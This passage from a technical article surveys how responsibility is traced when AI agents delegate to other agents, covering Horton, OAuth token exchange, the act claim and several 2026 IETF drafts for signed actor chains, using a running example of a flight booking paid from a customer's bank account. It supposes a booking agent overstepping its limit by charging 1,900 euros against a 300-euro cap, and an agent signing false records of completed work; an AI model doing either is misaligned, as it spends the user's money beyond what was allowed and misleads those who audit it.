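Alice cannot introduce Bob until the bank answers. If the bank's system is down, she can wait, or she can lend him her own access and take the blame for what he does with it. If Bob then brings in a reseller, and the reseller brings in a payment helper, the bank has to handle two more introductions.

Certificate schemes avoid this. Miller and colleagues mention two, SPKI, a certificate standard from 1999, and Petmail, an email design from 2004. With certificates, Alice signs a statement that the holder of Bob's public key may pay from the account. Bob later shows Carol the statement and proves that he has the matching private key. Carol need not have heard of Bob before. Bucci and colleagues recommend such certificates where connections are unreliable, because people can delegate offline and the certificate holds the delegation chain. Checking a long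 chain of signatures takes a lot of computation, but keyed hashes, which detect tampering with less computation, can replace the signatures. Miller and colleagues left to future work how to do what certificates do using object capabilities and no explicit cryptography.

In Dana's case the bank has to be online to pay for the ticket anyway, so one more message hardly matters. The overhead is greater when an agent starts a hundred sub-agents and only three ever use the account. The bank would create and keep ninety-seven unused stubs. It would also learn the names of Alice's suppliers, including those that never charge the account.

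In return, Carol learns of Bob before he can spend any money, and she has a list of everyone with access. She could also refuse to admit him, but Alice could then forward his payments through P2, and Carol would have the same charges in her log without Bob's name. Bucci and colleagues consider bans on further delegation a mistake because whoever holds the access can easily get around them, either by sharing the secret behind it or by forwarding the other party's requests.

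### What Karp asks of any system for sharing

Since Horton, Karp has continued to work on accountability as one item in a list of what sharing requires. *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012) presents Stiegler and Karp's early version of the list, which has six features. It contrasts these with the simple sharing of a workgroup, which fails when people in different organisations want to share only some things with each other.

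By 2026 the list had seven features. Karp says that Stiegler had forgotten revocation and agreed that it belonged there. Matt Rice objected that revocation already follows from the other features, and Miller, too, likes to call it "temporal attenuation", a narrowing of access in time. Karp listed it separately partly for tactical reasons, since some readers might otherwise believe a criticism from the 1980s that nobody can revoke a capability.

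The table applies the seven requirements, in the form that Bucci and colleagues give them, to Dana's booking.

| Requirement | What it means for the booking | Does Horton provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Alice can bring in Bob without undue delay | Yes, while the bank is online |
| Attenuated | Alice can pass on 300 euros' worth of access | Only if the bank offers limited accounts |
| Chained | Bob can pass his access to a reseller | Yes |
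| Composable | Bob can use Dana's account and his own airline contract in one request | Yes |
| Revocable | Bob can lose access while Alice keeps hers | Yes, but only Carol can do it |
| Accountable | Alice can make Bob responsible for what she passes to him | Yes, once Carol knows that he is independent |
| Cross-organisation | The companies need not trust each other | Yes, if all of them run Horton |

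In the draft by Bucci and colleagues, each party has to know only the party it delegated to directly. Dana holds Alice's company responsible, Alice's company turns to Bob's, and Bob's turns to the reseller. No party needs a globally recognised name, and the bank doesn't have to judge whether it has heard of the reseller. This is close to what Horton does by default, before Carol has evidence that anyone is independent. Once she has that evidence, however, Horton lets her skip a link, which is useful if Alice's company has gone bankrupt or if Alice and Bob are blaming each other.

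The list also changes what an identity is for. Karp's *CCG UseCase presentation* breaks access control into steps and defines the first, "Identify", as assigning a responsible party, but it advises designers not to start with identity. Accordingly, in Horton, Bob can pay because he holds the stub, and Carol uses the name on it to assign blame.

### Horton since 2007

Horton has seen little use. Miller and colleagues published complete demonstration versions in Java and E, and the Scala version, also a demonstration, came later as an example in the documentation of a capability library. The draft by Bucci and colleagues lists ten delegation technologies for AI agents, including SPKI, OAuth 2.1 and E, but omits Horton, even though one of Horton's designers edits the draft.

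In February 2026, Miller, one of Horton's developers, was working on Endo, a distributed object-capability system for JavaScript. Miller wanted its user interface to support selective revocation "like SCoopFS and Horton", so that a user could cut off some branches of a delegation chain and keep others. Miller expected to get this "much later", but Kris Kowal, a colleague on the project, replied that it would come soon. Their exchange in Karp's discussion did not mention plans to adopt the rest of the protocol.

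*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adopts the rule from capability theory that a delegate may receive weaker authority than its delegator but never stronger. An agent can therefore do only what everyone in its delegation chain is authorized to do. If Dana's 300-euro limit were part of the chain, no agent further along could spend more.

One likely reason for the slow adoption is that Horton adds responsibility tracking to systems that already pass authority as object capabilities, and few online services do. Carol's bank would have to rebuild its payment interface around references and stubs before it could introduce anyone. Bucci and colleagues note that most existing services base access on the caller's identity. They expect servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface through which agents reach such services, to rely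 on a longer-lived identity than the agent's own, such as that of the user who wrote the prompt. The bank's log would then again record that Dana bought the ticket.

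## Naming the actors in an OAuth token

Carol's bank is unlikely to rebuild its payment service around stubs and proxies, but it probably accepts OAuth tokens already. OAuth lets an application use somebody's account without knowing the password. When Dana connects a budgeting app to her bank, the app sends her to the bank's authorization server, where she signs in and approves the access. The server then gives the app an access token, which the app sends to the bank with each request. The token's claims typically identify the user (the subject), the permitted actions (the scope), the service that should accept the token (the audience), the issuer and the expiry time. OAuth is nearly two decades old, according to *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026). Its usual flow has one application between the user and the service, but Dana's booking has two agents between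 them.

### Exchanging one token for another

Jones and colleagues published their standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, in January 2020. The new token may be narrower than the old one or meant for a different service. To keep the example simple, suppose the bank's server handles every exchange that involves Dana's account. Alice's assistant has a token for Dana and wants one that it can send to Bob's booking agent. Its request has these fields, with the long official identifiers shortened:

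```
grant_type           token-exchange
subject_token        (Dana's token)
subject_token_type   jwt
actor_token          (the assistant's own token)
actor_token_type     jwt
audience             bob.example/booking-agent
scope                pay
```

The subject token identifies the person on whose behalf the assistant is asking. The actor token identifies the party that will act for her, in this case the assistant. Both are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed lists of claims. The server then does the following:

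1. It authenticates the program that sent the request. Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide whether to require this, but warn that without it, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.
2. It validates the subject token and the actor token, and returns an error if either is invalid.
3. It applies its own policy to decide whether the assistant may act for Dana at this service and with this scope.
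4. It issues the new token. If the scope differs from the one requested, the response has to include the actual scope.

The actor token is optional, but without one the server can only issue an impersonation token, which identifies only Dana. Even if the request includes an actor token, the server can still issue an impersonation token. A company that wants its agents to appear in other companies' logs therefore has to check the tokens it gets back as well as the requests it sends.

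### Dana's booking as two tokens

After the first hand-over, from Dana to the assistant, the assistant holds this token:

```json
{
  "iss": "carol.example",
  "aud": "bob.example/booking-agent",
  "exp": 1791975600,
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "pay",
  "act": { "sub": "alice.example/assistant" }
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the audience, `sub` the subject and `exp` the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The `act` claim identifies the actor.

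The assistant sends this token to the booking agent along with the request for a flight. The booking agent can't pay with it, because the bank's payment service is not in the audience. It has to make an exchange of its own, with the assistant's token as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. After this second hand-over, the booking agent holds:

```json
{
  "iss": "carol.example",
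  "aud": "payments.carol.example",
  "exp": 1791974700,
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bob.example/booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "alice.example/assistant" }
  }
}
```

Dana is still the subject. The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, Bob's booking agent, and the one nested inside it identifies the prior actor, Alice's assistant. To follow the authority from Dana to the payment, Carol reads the `act` claims from the inside out. If the booking agent passed the job to the fare buyer, and the fare buyer acted under its own name, the fare buyer would become the outermost actor and the other two would move one level in.

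Carol's log can now include the assistant but not the 300-euro limit, because neither token contains the limit. The claims inside `act` only identify a party, so an expiry time or spending limit there would have no effect. The limit could go into the scope, but each service defines its own scopes, so Carol's bank would have to offer one such as `pay-max-300`.

### Only the current actor counts

When the booking agent presents its token, the payment service may base its access decision on the top-level claims and the current actor. It must not consider prior actors in that decision, since Jones and colleagues describe them as "informational only".

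If Carol distrusts Alice's assistant, she can block it from paying directly. But when it works through Bob's agent, the payment service is not allowed to refuse a charge on the grounds that the assistant appears further down the chain. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, the bank's list would have to allow the whole compound name, "B for (A for D)", so Carol could refuse every request in which the assistant took part.

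There are still good reasons for the rule. The payment service relies entirely on the authorization server for evidence that the assistant was involved. If including a respectable name deep in the chain could increase access, people would look for ways to get such names into their tokens. Carol's authorization server is also a better place to stop the assistant, because it can refuse the exchange before the booking agent gets a token.

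The list of prior actors is the most useful part of the token for an investigator. It doesn't affect whether the payment goes through, but Dana can use it to see that Alice's company is worth contacting.

### Permission in advance

A separate claim, `may_act`, states in advance who is allowed to become the actor. Dana's original token, the one that the assistant used as a subject token, might contain:

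```json
{
  "iss": "carol.example",
  "aud": "carol.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "view pay",
  "may_act": { "sub": "alice.example/assistant" }
}
```

If another program gets hold of this token and tries to exchange it using its own actor token, the names won't match and the server can refuse. The standard permits this check but doesn't require it.

Like `act`, the `may_act` claim only identifies a party. It can't end the assistant's authority on Friday or limit its spending to 300 euros. It also works only if the issuer knows the next actor in advance. In Dana's case, the bank's server could name the booking agent in the assistant's token because the assistant asked for a token addressed to that agent. The server could not name a fare buyer that Bob's company would start ten minutes later, because the fare buyer had no identity yet.

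### What happens when agents reuse the same token

Each token exchange requires an extra request, and developers often skip it. *Quarkus OAuth Token Exchange* (Eisele, 2026) says that many systems copy the incoming token into every further call and configure each service to accept it. Teams sometimes accept the risk inside a closed network, where one platform issues all the tokens and every service has the same controls. Eisele thinks the problem becomes much more visible when calls cross into other companies' systems.

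If the assistant and the booking agent both forward Dana's original token and the bank accepts it, Carol's log records the payment as Dana's, because the token has no `act` claim. The token also has Dana's full scope, because no server had a chance to narrow it, so Bob's agent can view her transactions as well as make payments. If the token leaks, a thief can use it at every service along the way.

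A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server often stands between an agent and another service, such as the bank's, and the easiest way to reach that service is to forward the agent's token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) calls this "token passthrough" and notes that the protocol's authorization specification forbids it. One reason is that a client can use its token directly at the service behind the MCP server, bypassing rate limits, request checks and traffic monitoring that may depend on the token's audience. Another is accountability, since the MCP server can't tell its clients apart when they call with tokens that somebody else issued upstream. Under the protocol's July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), authorization servers issue access tokens for use at the MCP server itself.

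Following this rule doesn't guarantee a useful log. An MCP server could call the bank with its own password instead of forwarding the agent's token, and Carol would then see the MCP server but not Dana. The rule prevents one party from passing for another, but the server still has to exchange the token, with an actor token, for both names to reach the bank.

An intruder can also benefit when a service accepts a token without establishing who is behind it. In 2025, a flaw involving Microsoft Entra's internal "actor tokens" allowed attackers to impersonate users in other companies' directories while leaving little trace in those companies' logs.

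### What the standard leaves open

Even when everyone exchanges tokens properly, RFC 8693 has three gaps that matter for tracing responsibility.

"OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" (Jones et al.) treats the exchange as a one-time event that creates no lasting link between the original token and the new one. Suppose Dana's assistant delegates to a booking agent, which gets its token at 10:39. Dana cancels the assistant's access at 10:40, and the booking agent pays at 10:42. The payment may well go through, because the standard doesn't require systems to pass the cancellation on, though some may do so. The booking agent's token also doesn't have to refer to the assistant's, so an investigator may have to match the two using the authorization server's logs, if it kept any.

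The standard also shows what a nested chain looks like, but it does not limit the chain's length or set rules for extending or checking it. A server could leave the assistant out of the booking agent's token, and Carol would receive a valid token with a shorter history. The standard notes that identifying an actor may take both a name and the issuer of that name, but it does not require the issuer, even though two companies could easily each have an agent called `assistant-1`.

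Finally, nobody signs the individual steps. The authorization server signs the finished token, including the statement that Alice's assistant was a prior actor. If Alice's company denies this, Carol can only produce a token that her own bank wrote. Horton's unsigned logs have the same weakness, though the bank's signature prevents anyone else from changing the token.

Several proposals address these gaps, most of them with agents in mind.

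### Rules for building the chain

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, keeps the `act` claim and makes it more precise. The proposal even uses a similar example, in which a user named Alice has an AI agent book a business trip through a travel provider's booking tool. Under its rules, the chain in Dana's case becomes:

```json
"sub": "dana",
"sub_profile": "user",
"act": {
  "sub": "booking-agent",
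  "iss": "bob.example",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant",
    "iss": "alice.example",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

Each actor now has an `iss` value, which identifies the naming system its name belongs to, not who signed the token. Each should also have a `sub_profile` label, such as `user`, `service` or `ai_agent`. Carol's bank could use the label to require Dana's confirmation whenever an AI agent tries to pay more than 1,000 euros, which would have stopped the 1,900-euro charge. If the label is missing, a service with such rules has to treat the actor as unclassified and should apply its stricter policy.

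The labels can hide an AI agent's involvement when combined with the rule about prior actors. In McGuinness's example, the current actor is a booking tool labelled `service`, and the AI agent that called it is nested inside as a prior actor. A bank that checks only the current actor would see an ordinary service, although an AI agent started the transaction. McGuinness lets an authorization server consider prior actors when deciding whether to issue a token, but leaves this to each deployment.

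If there is a new actor, the authorization server puts it on the outside of the chain and nests the entire old chain beneath it, unchanged. If there isn't, the server copies the old chain exactly. It may omit the `act` claim only when no delegation has taken place. If it can't preserve an existing chain, it must reject the request.

The same applies to chains that are too long. Every server must set a maximum and refuse any hand-over that would exceed it, rather than quietly drop the oldest actors. McGuinness recommends supporting at least four actors for work that crosses company boundaries. The assistant, the booking agent and the fare buyer make three. If the fare buyer brought in a reseller's agent, which then brought in a payment helper, a server with a limit of four would refuse the last hand-over. This could inconvenience the customer, but a failed booking is easier to sort out than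 a completed one whose record omits the first agent.

Besides an actor token, McGuinness accepts other grounds for naming an actor, including a chain that a trusted server has already established and a record of the user's consent. A difference between the application's identifier and the user's is not enough.

An issuer can also tie a token to the current actor's key, as with a workload credential, but the chain does not include the prior actors' keys. McGuinness says nobody should treat those actors as independently authenticated, because the only evidence for them is the current token issuer's signature. Servers that follow the proposal therefore won't lose names, but Carol still has to trust that they recorded the right ones.

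### Dana's consent to a named agent

Token exchange begins with a subject token, and RFC 8693 doesn't explain how the assistant should get one or whether Dana should hear about it. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, add the agent to the ordinary OAuth sign-in:

1. Alice's app sends Dana to the bank's authorization server, with a new field, `requested_actor`, that identifies the assistant.
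2. The server can show Dana a consent screen with the name of the app, the name of the assistant and the access it is asking for.
3. If she agrees, the server gives the app a short-lived code tied to Dana, the app and the assistant.
4. The app returns the code with an actor token from the assistant.
5. The server checks that the actor token belongs to the agent that Dana approved, and issues an access token with the assistant in the `act` claim.

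This gives Carol evidence that Dana approved this particular assistant. If Alice's company replaces it with a different agent that has its own identity, the check in step 5 fails. But the company could change the language model or the instructions behind the same identity, and Dana's old consent would still appear to cover the changed assistant.

The draft's consent screen is optional and covers only the first hand-over, so Dana approves the assistant but is never asked about the booking agent.

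### Crossing between companies

So far the bank's server has handled every exchange. In practice, Alice's company, Bob's company and the bank probably each run an authorization server, and a token from one means little to the others. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to cross from one to the next. For the payment, it works as follows:

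1. The booking agent asks the authorization server at Bob's company for a signed grant addressed to the bank's server.
2. It presents the grant to the bank's server.
3. The bank's server checks the signature against the public key of Bob's server, identifies Dana and issues its own access token.
4. The booking agent uses that token to pay.

The two servers must already have agreed to trust each other. The bank then relies on Bob's server's claim that Dana is behind the request. That requires a lot of trust in Bob's company, since its agent's actions may later be disputed. A cautious bank would accept such grants only for customers who had themselves linked their accounts to Bob's company.

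Each server may also add, remove or change claims. It often has to change how a person is identified, since Dana may be `dana@alice.example` at one company and customer 4471 at another, and it may remove information that the next company doesn't need. Schwenkschuster and colleagues say that services need to know on whose behalf a request began, but they treat the list of earlier services as optional and don't define a format for the claims that a server carries over. The assistant could therefore disappear from the chain between Alice's company and Bob's without anyone violating this specification. McGuinness intends the actor profile to work with identity chaining, and the profile's ban on dropping actors would close this gap if all three companies adopted it.

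### One payment inside the bank

Once the booking agent's request reaches Carol's bank, it may pass through a gateway, a fraud check and a ledger. Forwarding the booking agent's access token to each of them would bring back the problems of token reuse. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a separate token for each transaction, which works only inside one trust domain and lasts for minutes at most. The gateway exchanges the access token for one that looks roughly like this, leaving out its times:

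```json
{
  "aud": "carol.example",
  "txn": "7f3c-91d0",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "payments.charge",
  "req_wl": "gateway.carol.example",
  "tctx": { "action": "PAY", "amount": "1900.00", "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

Each service passes the token on unchanged, so the fraud check and the ledger both use the amount the gateway submitted. The `txn` value identifies the transaction. If every service logs it, Carol can find all the entries for Dana's charge with one search. The services must not log the complete token, because someone who finds it in a log could use it again before it expires.

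The basic design has no field for the booking agent. The `req_wl` field identifies the program that requested the transaction token, here the bank's own gateway. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the agent through the `act` claim, and McGuinness's profile does much the same. Without one of these additions, the bank would know at the gateway that Bob's agent was paying, but could lose the agent's name before recording the payment in the ledger.

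A service may sometimes replace one transaction token with another. The replacement must keep the transaction identifier and must not allow any new actions. It must also preserve the list of programs that requested the earlier tokens, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues do not specify how.

### A record for each hand-over

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose a claim called `delegation_chain`, which goes into the token alongside `act`. Their reason is that `act` gives only the identity of each actor, on the authorization server's word, without the limits that applied at each step. The new claim contains a signed record of each hand-over, with the latest one first. The booking agent's token might include this one, again with shortened identifiers:

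```json
"delegation_chain": [
  {
    "delegator_id": "alice.example/assistant",
    "delegatee_id": "bob.example/booking-agent",
    "delegation_timestamp": 1791974340,
    "scope": "pay",
    "operation_summary": "Book a flight for under 300 euros",
    "root_evidence_ref": "dana-consent-5512",
    "delegator_signature": "...",
    "as_signature": "..."
  }
]
```

The last field is the authorization server's signature, which every record must have. Liu and colleagues recommend that the delegator, here the assistant, also sign the same contents. With both signatures, the bank's server can't invent a hand-over by itself, and Alice's company can't easily deny one that took place. If only the server signs, Carol has somewhat more detail than `act` provides but no better proof.

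The summary in the example is for people to read. A separate field can contain a policy that software enforces, such as a maximum price. Each hand-over may only keep or narrow the previous policy. Both fields are optional. Even a signed record with the 300-euro limit wouldn't show whether the booking agent ignored it, because the assistant sends its instructions in a separate message, which might not match the record.

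The authorization server can also pause a hand-over to ask the user. Liu and colleagues suggest this for agents that are new to the user, for risky operations and for hand-overs to another company's systems. Dana could then refuse the booking agent before it had any access to her account. If the server asked her about every sub-agent, she would soon click "yes" out of habit, so it would have to ask only in cases like this one.

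Bob's agent does not sign the record, so nothing corresponds to the acceptance step in the logic of Lampson and colleagues. Bob's company could say that its agent used the token without seeing the terms in the record. Carol also needs a trusted copy of the assistant's public key to check its signature. If nobody can find one, she has to treat the signature as unverifiable. Finding a copy could be difficult if Dana complains in January and the agent that signed in October existed for only forty seconds.

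### How far each proposal has got

Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it lapses after six months unless its authors submit a new version. Flanagan warns that discussion of a proposal in the OAuth working group doesn't mean the group has accepted it. The proposals above differ widely in status.

| Proposal | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining | July 2026 | Working-group draft, in the queue for publication as a standard in August 2026 |
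| Transaction tokens | July 2026 | Working-group draft, due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| Actor profile | April 2026 | Individual draft with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents | April 2026 | Individual draft with an expiry date of 13 October 2026 |
| `delegation_chain` | June 2026 | Individual draft with an expiry date of 8 December 2026 |
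| Agents acting on behalf of users | August 2025 | Expired in February 2026 |

The IETF's announcement on identity chaining mentions strong support in the working group and many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source authorization server.

The more settled work carries Dana's identity between companies and keeps payment details intact within a single company. The proposals to keep every agent in the chain and to have agents sign their own hand-overs don't yet have the same backing. A bank that starts in December 2026 can already use `act` and require an actor token in every exchange. But it would have to agree with Alice's and Bob's companies, by contract if necessary, that none of their servers will drop a name.

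## Proving that each hand-over took place

A validly signed token can carry a false delegation history, as Chiradeep (2026) warned the OAuth working group in February. The signature does not prove that the agents listed in the token ever dealt with each other.

A false history can do harm even though it doesn't affect whether a payment goes through. Under the token exchange standard, services are supposed to ignore prior actors when they decide on access, so a made-up name deep in the chain doesn't gain anyone access. But auditors rely on the history to see who was involved, and companies cite it as evidence that a person started the job. If Carol's log lists the wrong assistant, Dana will demand her money from a company that has never heard of her, and nobody will contact Alice's company.

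In response to the warning, Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services said that each authorization server should judge such risks for itself. Lombardo agreed that chains of actors need a standard, but noted that these chains also reveal past interactions. Chiradeep objected that people can only weigh a risk they have heard of, and knew of no mainstream authorization server that checked the integrity of a delegation chain.

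### Permitted names, server records and signatures

The weakest remedy is to name the permitted actors in advance, as the `may_act` claim does. This blocks unlisted agents but doesn't prove that a listed agent acted. The list also has to exist before the assistant has chosen a booking agent. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who co-wrote the proposal for asking users to approve a named agent, pointed out in the same discussion that listing every candidate could make tokens massive. Under a draft submitted to the IETF in August 2026, an upstream authorization server can instead validate the path once it is known, before issuing tokens.

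A server can also check each chain against its own records. When the booking agent presents the assistant's token, the server looks up what it issued and to whom, and adds the booking agent to that history. This works if the server is honest and handled all the earlier exchanges. However, every hand-over has to wait for the server, and an outage stops all delegation.

The server's records are little use to anyone who can't see them, so *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) has the server sign a receipt for each actor it adds. The receipts are linked and travel in the token, so Carol doesn't have to rely only on whichever server issued the latest one. But the receipts are still statements by servers, and McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* that a dishonest or compromised server could add an actor that never took part.

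The strongest remedy is for each actor to sign its own step, using a private key that the server doesn't have.

### The actor-chain draft

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in detail. It is an individual draft from June 2026 that expires on 17 December, and its four authors work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka. An earlier version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (February 2026), would have replaced the nested `act` claim with a new one. The June version keeps `act` as the only list of actors in the token, because two lists could describe different histories.

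Every job, or workflow, gets a random identifier, `acti`. The server that starts the job creates the identifier, and all later tokens for that job carry it unchanged, even when the job moves to another company. Ordinary token exchange lacks this link, which lets Carol and Bob's company each search their own records for the same booking. The identifier must not reveal anything about the job or the parties, and the server may not reuse it while anyone might still need it to check old evidence.

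A party joins the chain only when it passes authority to another party. When the assistant sends a token to the booking agent, the chain contains only the assistant. The booking agent joins when it requests a token for the payment service. The payment service never joins, because it charges the account and passes nothing on. If receiving a token were enough, anyone could add a respectable bank to a chain by sending the bank a token. A party can also appear twice, for instance if the booking agent goes back to the assistant for Dana's passport number and the assistant then passes authority on again.

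In a declared chain, one of the draft's two kinds of chain, the authorization server vouches for the list of actors. Prasad and colleagues say this is safe only if an actor does not collude with its home server, the one where it normally exchanges its tokens. That assumption may be reasonable inside a single bank. But Bob's company runs both the booking agent and that agent's home server, so Carol would be relying on Bob's company to monitor itself.

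In a verified chain, each actor also signs a step proof, a statement of its own part in the hand-over. The first actor chooses the kind of chain at the start of the workflow, and nobody can change it afterwards, so Bob's company can't turn a signed chain into an unsigned one. How much of the chain each recipient sees is a separate choice. The example below uses a verified chain that shows everyone all the actors.

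### The booking in two signed steps

The draft links the steps using hashes, which are short values computed from data. Anyone with the data can recompute its hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find other data that has the same hash.

Suppose again that the bank's server handles every exchange. The booking then goes as follows:

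1. The assistant asks the server to start a workflow. The server returns the identifier, here `w58`, and a random starting value called the seed.
2. The assistant signs a step proof, P1, and sends it to the server.
3. The server checks P1 and issues a token addressed to the booking agent.
4. The booking agent checks that token, signs its own step proof, P2, and sends both to the server.
5. The server checks them and issues a token addressed to the payment service.
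6. The booking agent checks the new token and uses it to pay.

In simplified form, the two actors sign this:

```
             P1                  P2
signed by    assistant           booking agent
workflow     w58                 w58
previous     seed                C1
user         dana                dana
actors       assistant           assistant, booking agent
target       booking agent       payment service
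time         10:38               10:39
```

C1 is the server's commitment to the first step. The server computes one for each step it accepts:

```
C1 = hash(w58, seed, hash(P1), ...)
C2 = hash(w58, C1,   hash(P2), ...)
```

The dots stand for the name of the server, the kind of chain, the hash function and a version label. The server signs a small record of the commitment and its inputs, and puts it in the token. P2 includes C1, so the booking agent's signature also covers the assistant's step, although the booking agent never sees P1. If someone later changed one character of P1, its hash would no longer match the one in C1. Changing C1 to match would invalidate P2 and C2.

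Each token carries only the latest commitment record, so this part of the token doesn't grow as the chain gets longer. The step proofs aren't stored in the token, and the server should keep them.

The server also checks the time in each proof, typically allowing about a minute's difference from its own clock. If the booking agent sends exactly the same proof again because the connection failed, the server treats it as a retry and returns the same result.

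Both sides of the hand-over have now signed something about it. P1 names the booking agent as the target, and P2 lists the assistant as the previous actor. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) shows why both signatures are useful. It compares a signed list, a variant that uses a Merkle chain (another structure built from hashes) and a graph in which both companies sign each hand-over. In the list and the Merkle variant, only the receiving company authorizes the link, so someone who steals that company's key can claim that another company gave the receiving company a job. In the co-signed graph, this claim fails because the other company's signature is missing. Under the rules of Prasad and colleagues, a thief with the booking agent's key would also need a token addressed to the booking agent, because the server must check that whoever exchanges a token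 was meant to receive it.

### Who notices a change

| Change | Who can notice it at once | What an auditor can find later |
|---|---|---|
| The booking agent leaves the assistant out of P2 | The server, which compares P2 with the incoming token | Nothing, because the server refuses the exchange |
| The server leaves the assistant out of the new token | The booking agent, which compares the token with P2 | P2 still lists the assistant |
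| The server swaps the two actors | The booking agent | P2 contains C1, so it must come after P1 |
| The server inserts a reseller that took no part | The booking agent | The reseller never signed a step proof |

The payment service isn't in the middle column. It can check the server's signature on the token and on the commitment, but it doesn't have P1 or P2, so it can't check what the actors signed. Prasad and colleagues let services that only receive a token decide whether to check the commitment, but require servers and actors that extend the chain to check it.

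In most rows, immediate detection depends on the booking agent and the server checking each other. If they collude, the payment service may accept a false chain. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't prevent every such case as it happens. An auditor who asks for the step proofs can still expose an invented reseller, because the colluding parties can't sign on its behalf.

Leaving out a real actor is harder to expose. Alice's company could use P1 and the token it received to prove that its assistant took part. It would do this to collect a commission, but probably not if that would draw it into a dispute over 1,900 euros. Dana knows which assistant she used, so her complaint may be the only reason anyone looks for P1.

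McGuinness proposes putting the signed proofs in the token itself, with the newest first. The payment service could then check the assistant's signature before charging the account. But the token gets longer with each hand-over, and Carol needs a trusted way to find the public key of every agent whose proof she relies on, when there are usually more agents than servers. The protection also works only if Carol refuses tokens without proofs, since a dishonest server that invents an actor will leave the proof out.

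McGuinness also compares this with the hand-over records of Liu and colleagues. The assistant can sign these records, but its signature doesn't fix which service the token is for. When the records pass from one company to another, servers sign them again.

*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the server from the hand-over, much as SPKI certificates do. The server issues the first token and ties it to the assistant's key, the assistant signs a narrower token for the booking agent, and the service that finally receives the request checks the whole chain.

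### Accepting the job

P2 shows that the booking agent used the authority it received. If the booking agent had accepted the job and then done nothing, P2 would not exist, and the chain would contain only the assistant. Dana would have no flight, and Bob's company could say its agent never accepted the job.

To cover this case, Prasad and colleagues add an optional acknowledgment, `hop_ack`, which the receiver signs to accept responsibility for one hop (a single hand-over). The booking agent's acknowledgment would look roughly like this:

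```
signed by        booking agent
workflow         w58
commitment       C1
token received   t-301
target           booking agent
status           accepted
```

The booking agent may sign an acknowledgment only after it has finished the job or stored enough information to recover it after a crash. If the companies' rules require an acknowledgment, the assistant has to treat the job as not accepted until a valid one arrives. If none arrives, it could try another booking agent. Signing an acknowledgment doesn't add the booking agent to the chain. Prasad and colleagues also suggest using acknowledgments for billing, so that an agent charges only for work it agreed to do.

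An acknowledgment could also help with the 300-euro limit. The "target" in a step proof can contain more than the recipient's name, and companies can add their own fields. These fields are meant to describe where the request is going, but Alice's and Bob's companies could agree to use one for a maximum price. The assistant would then sign the limit in P1. The booking agent would have to repeat the exact target in its acknowledgment, so Bob's company could no longer say that the limit never arrived.

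The booking agent could still ignore the price limit. Its next step proof has a new target, the payment service, and the draft has no rule for copying the limit into that proof. To stop the charge, the bank would have to require the limit there as well.

An acknowledgment also doesn't show that the receiver did the job correctly. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for signed delegation chains, adds records of completed work, but by default the agent that did the work signs them, so Bob's agent could sign a statement that it had found Dana an excellent flight even if it hadn't. The protocol allows a second signature from another party, but its first version doesn't require one.

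### Chains that cross company boundaries

If the booking agent's token comes from a server at Bob's company, the payment service may not trust it. Under the draft by Prasad and colleagues, the booking agent then exchanges the token at the bank's server for a local one, which keeps the workflow identifier, the list of actors and the commitment. The bank's server doesn't join the chain, because it has only translated the token.

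If the bank's server also translates Dana's name into its own customer number, it has to keep a record linking the two. The signed steps don't prove that the link is correct, because the chain of actors would still be valid if the server picked another customer's number by mistake.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out ten requirements for chains between companies but proposes no mechanism. One is that the recipient can verify that no agent in the chain has changed the user's identity. The signed steps meet this requirement within one server's domain, but not when a server translates the name. Another is that each agent passes on no more authority than it received, and that the recipient can verify this from what it was sent. Prasad and colleagues restrict where each token can be used, but have no rule comparing the booking agent's permissions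 with the assistant's.

Reece also wants the recipient to be able to decide without contacting the company where the chain began. Calling Alice's company during payment would take time, fail whenever its systems were down, and reveal to the company each time where its agent's authority was used. The draft by Prasad and colleagues meets this requirement fairly well, because the payment service can check its local token on its own. The booking agent still needs a server for each hand-over, but not one run by Alice's company.

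No single company sees the whole chain, so each has to keep a record of its own part that others can combine with theirs. The shared workflow identifier and the linked commitments suit this well. If Alice's company keeps P1 and Bob's keeps P2, an investigator can join the two at C1.

Before any of this, the bank has to know that `bob.example` belongs to Bob's company. Reece separates getting a company's public keys, which software can do, from establishing which real company they belong to. No protocol can remove the need to establish this once. Afterwards, Bob's company can use each old key to vouch for the next, so the bank doesn't have to repeat the check when the keys change.

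Reece's last requirement would have helped Dana most. Under it, certain actions, such as payments above a threshold, should need a person's approval at the moment they happen, and no agent in the chain should be able to remove that condition. The approval has to apply to one exact action and work only once. Reece describes two implementations that handle much of this, but neither can yet pass the condition along the chain. Reece also reports having an implementation that covers all ten requirements, and leaves the details for later documents.

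### What the signatures cost

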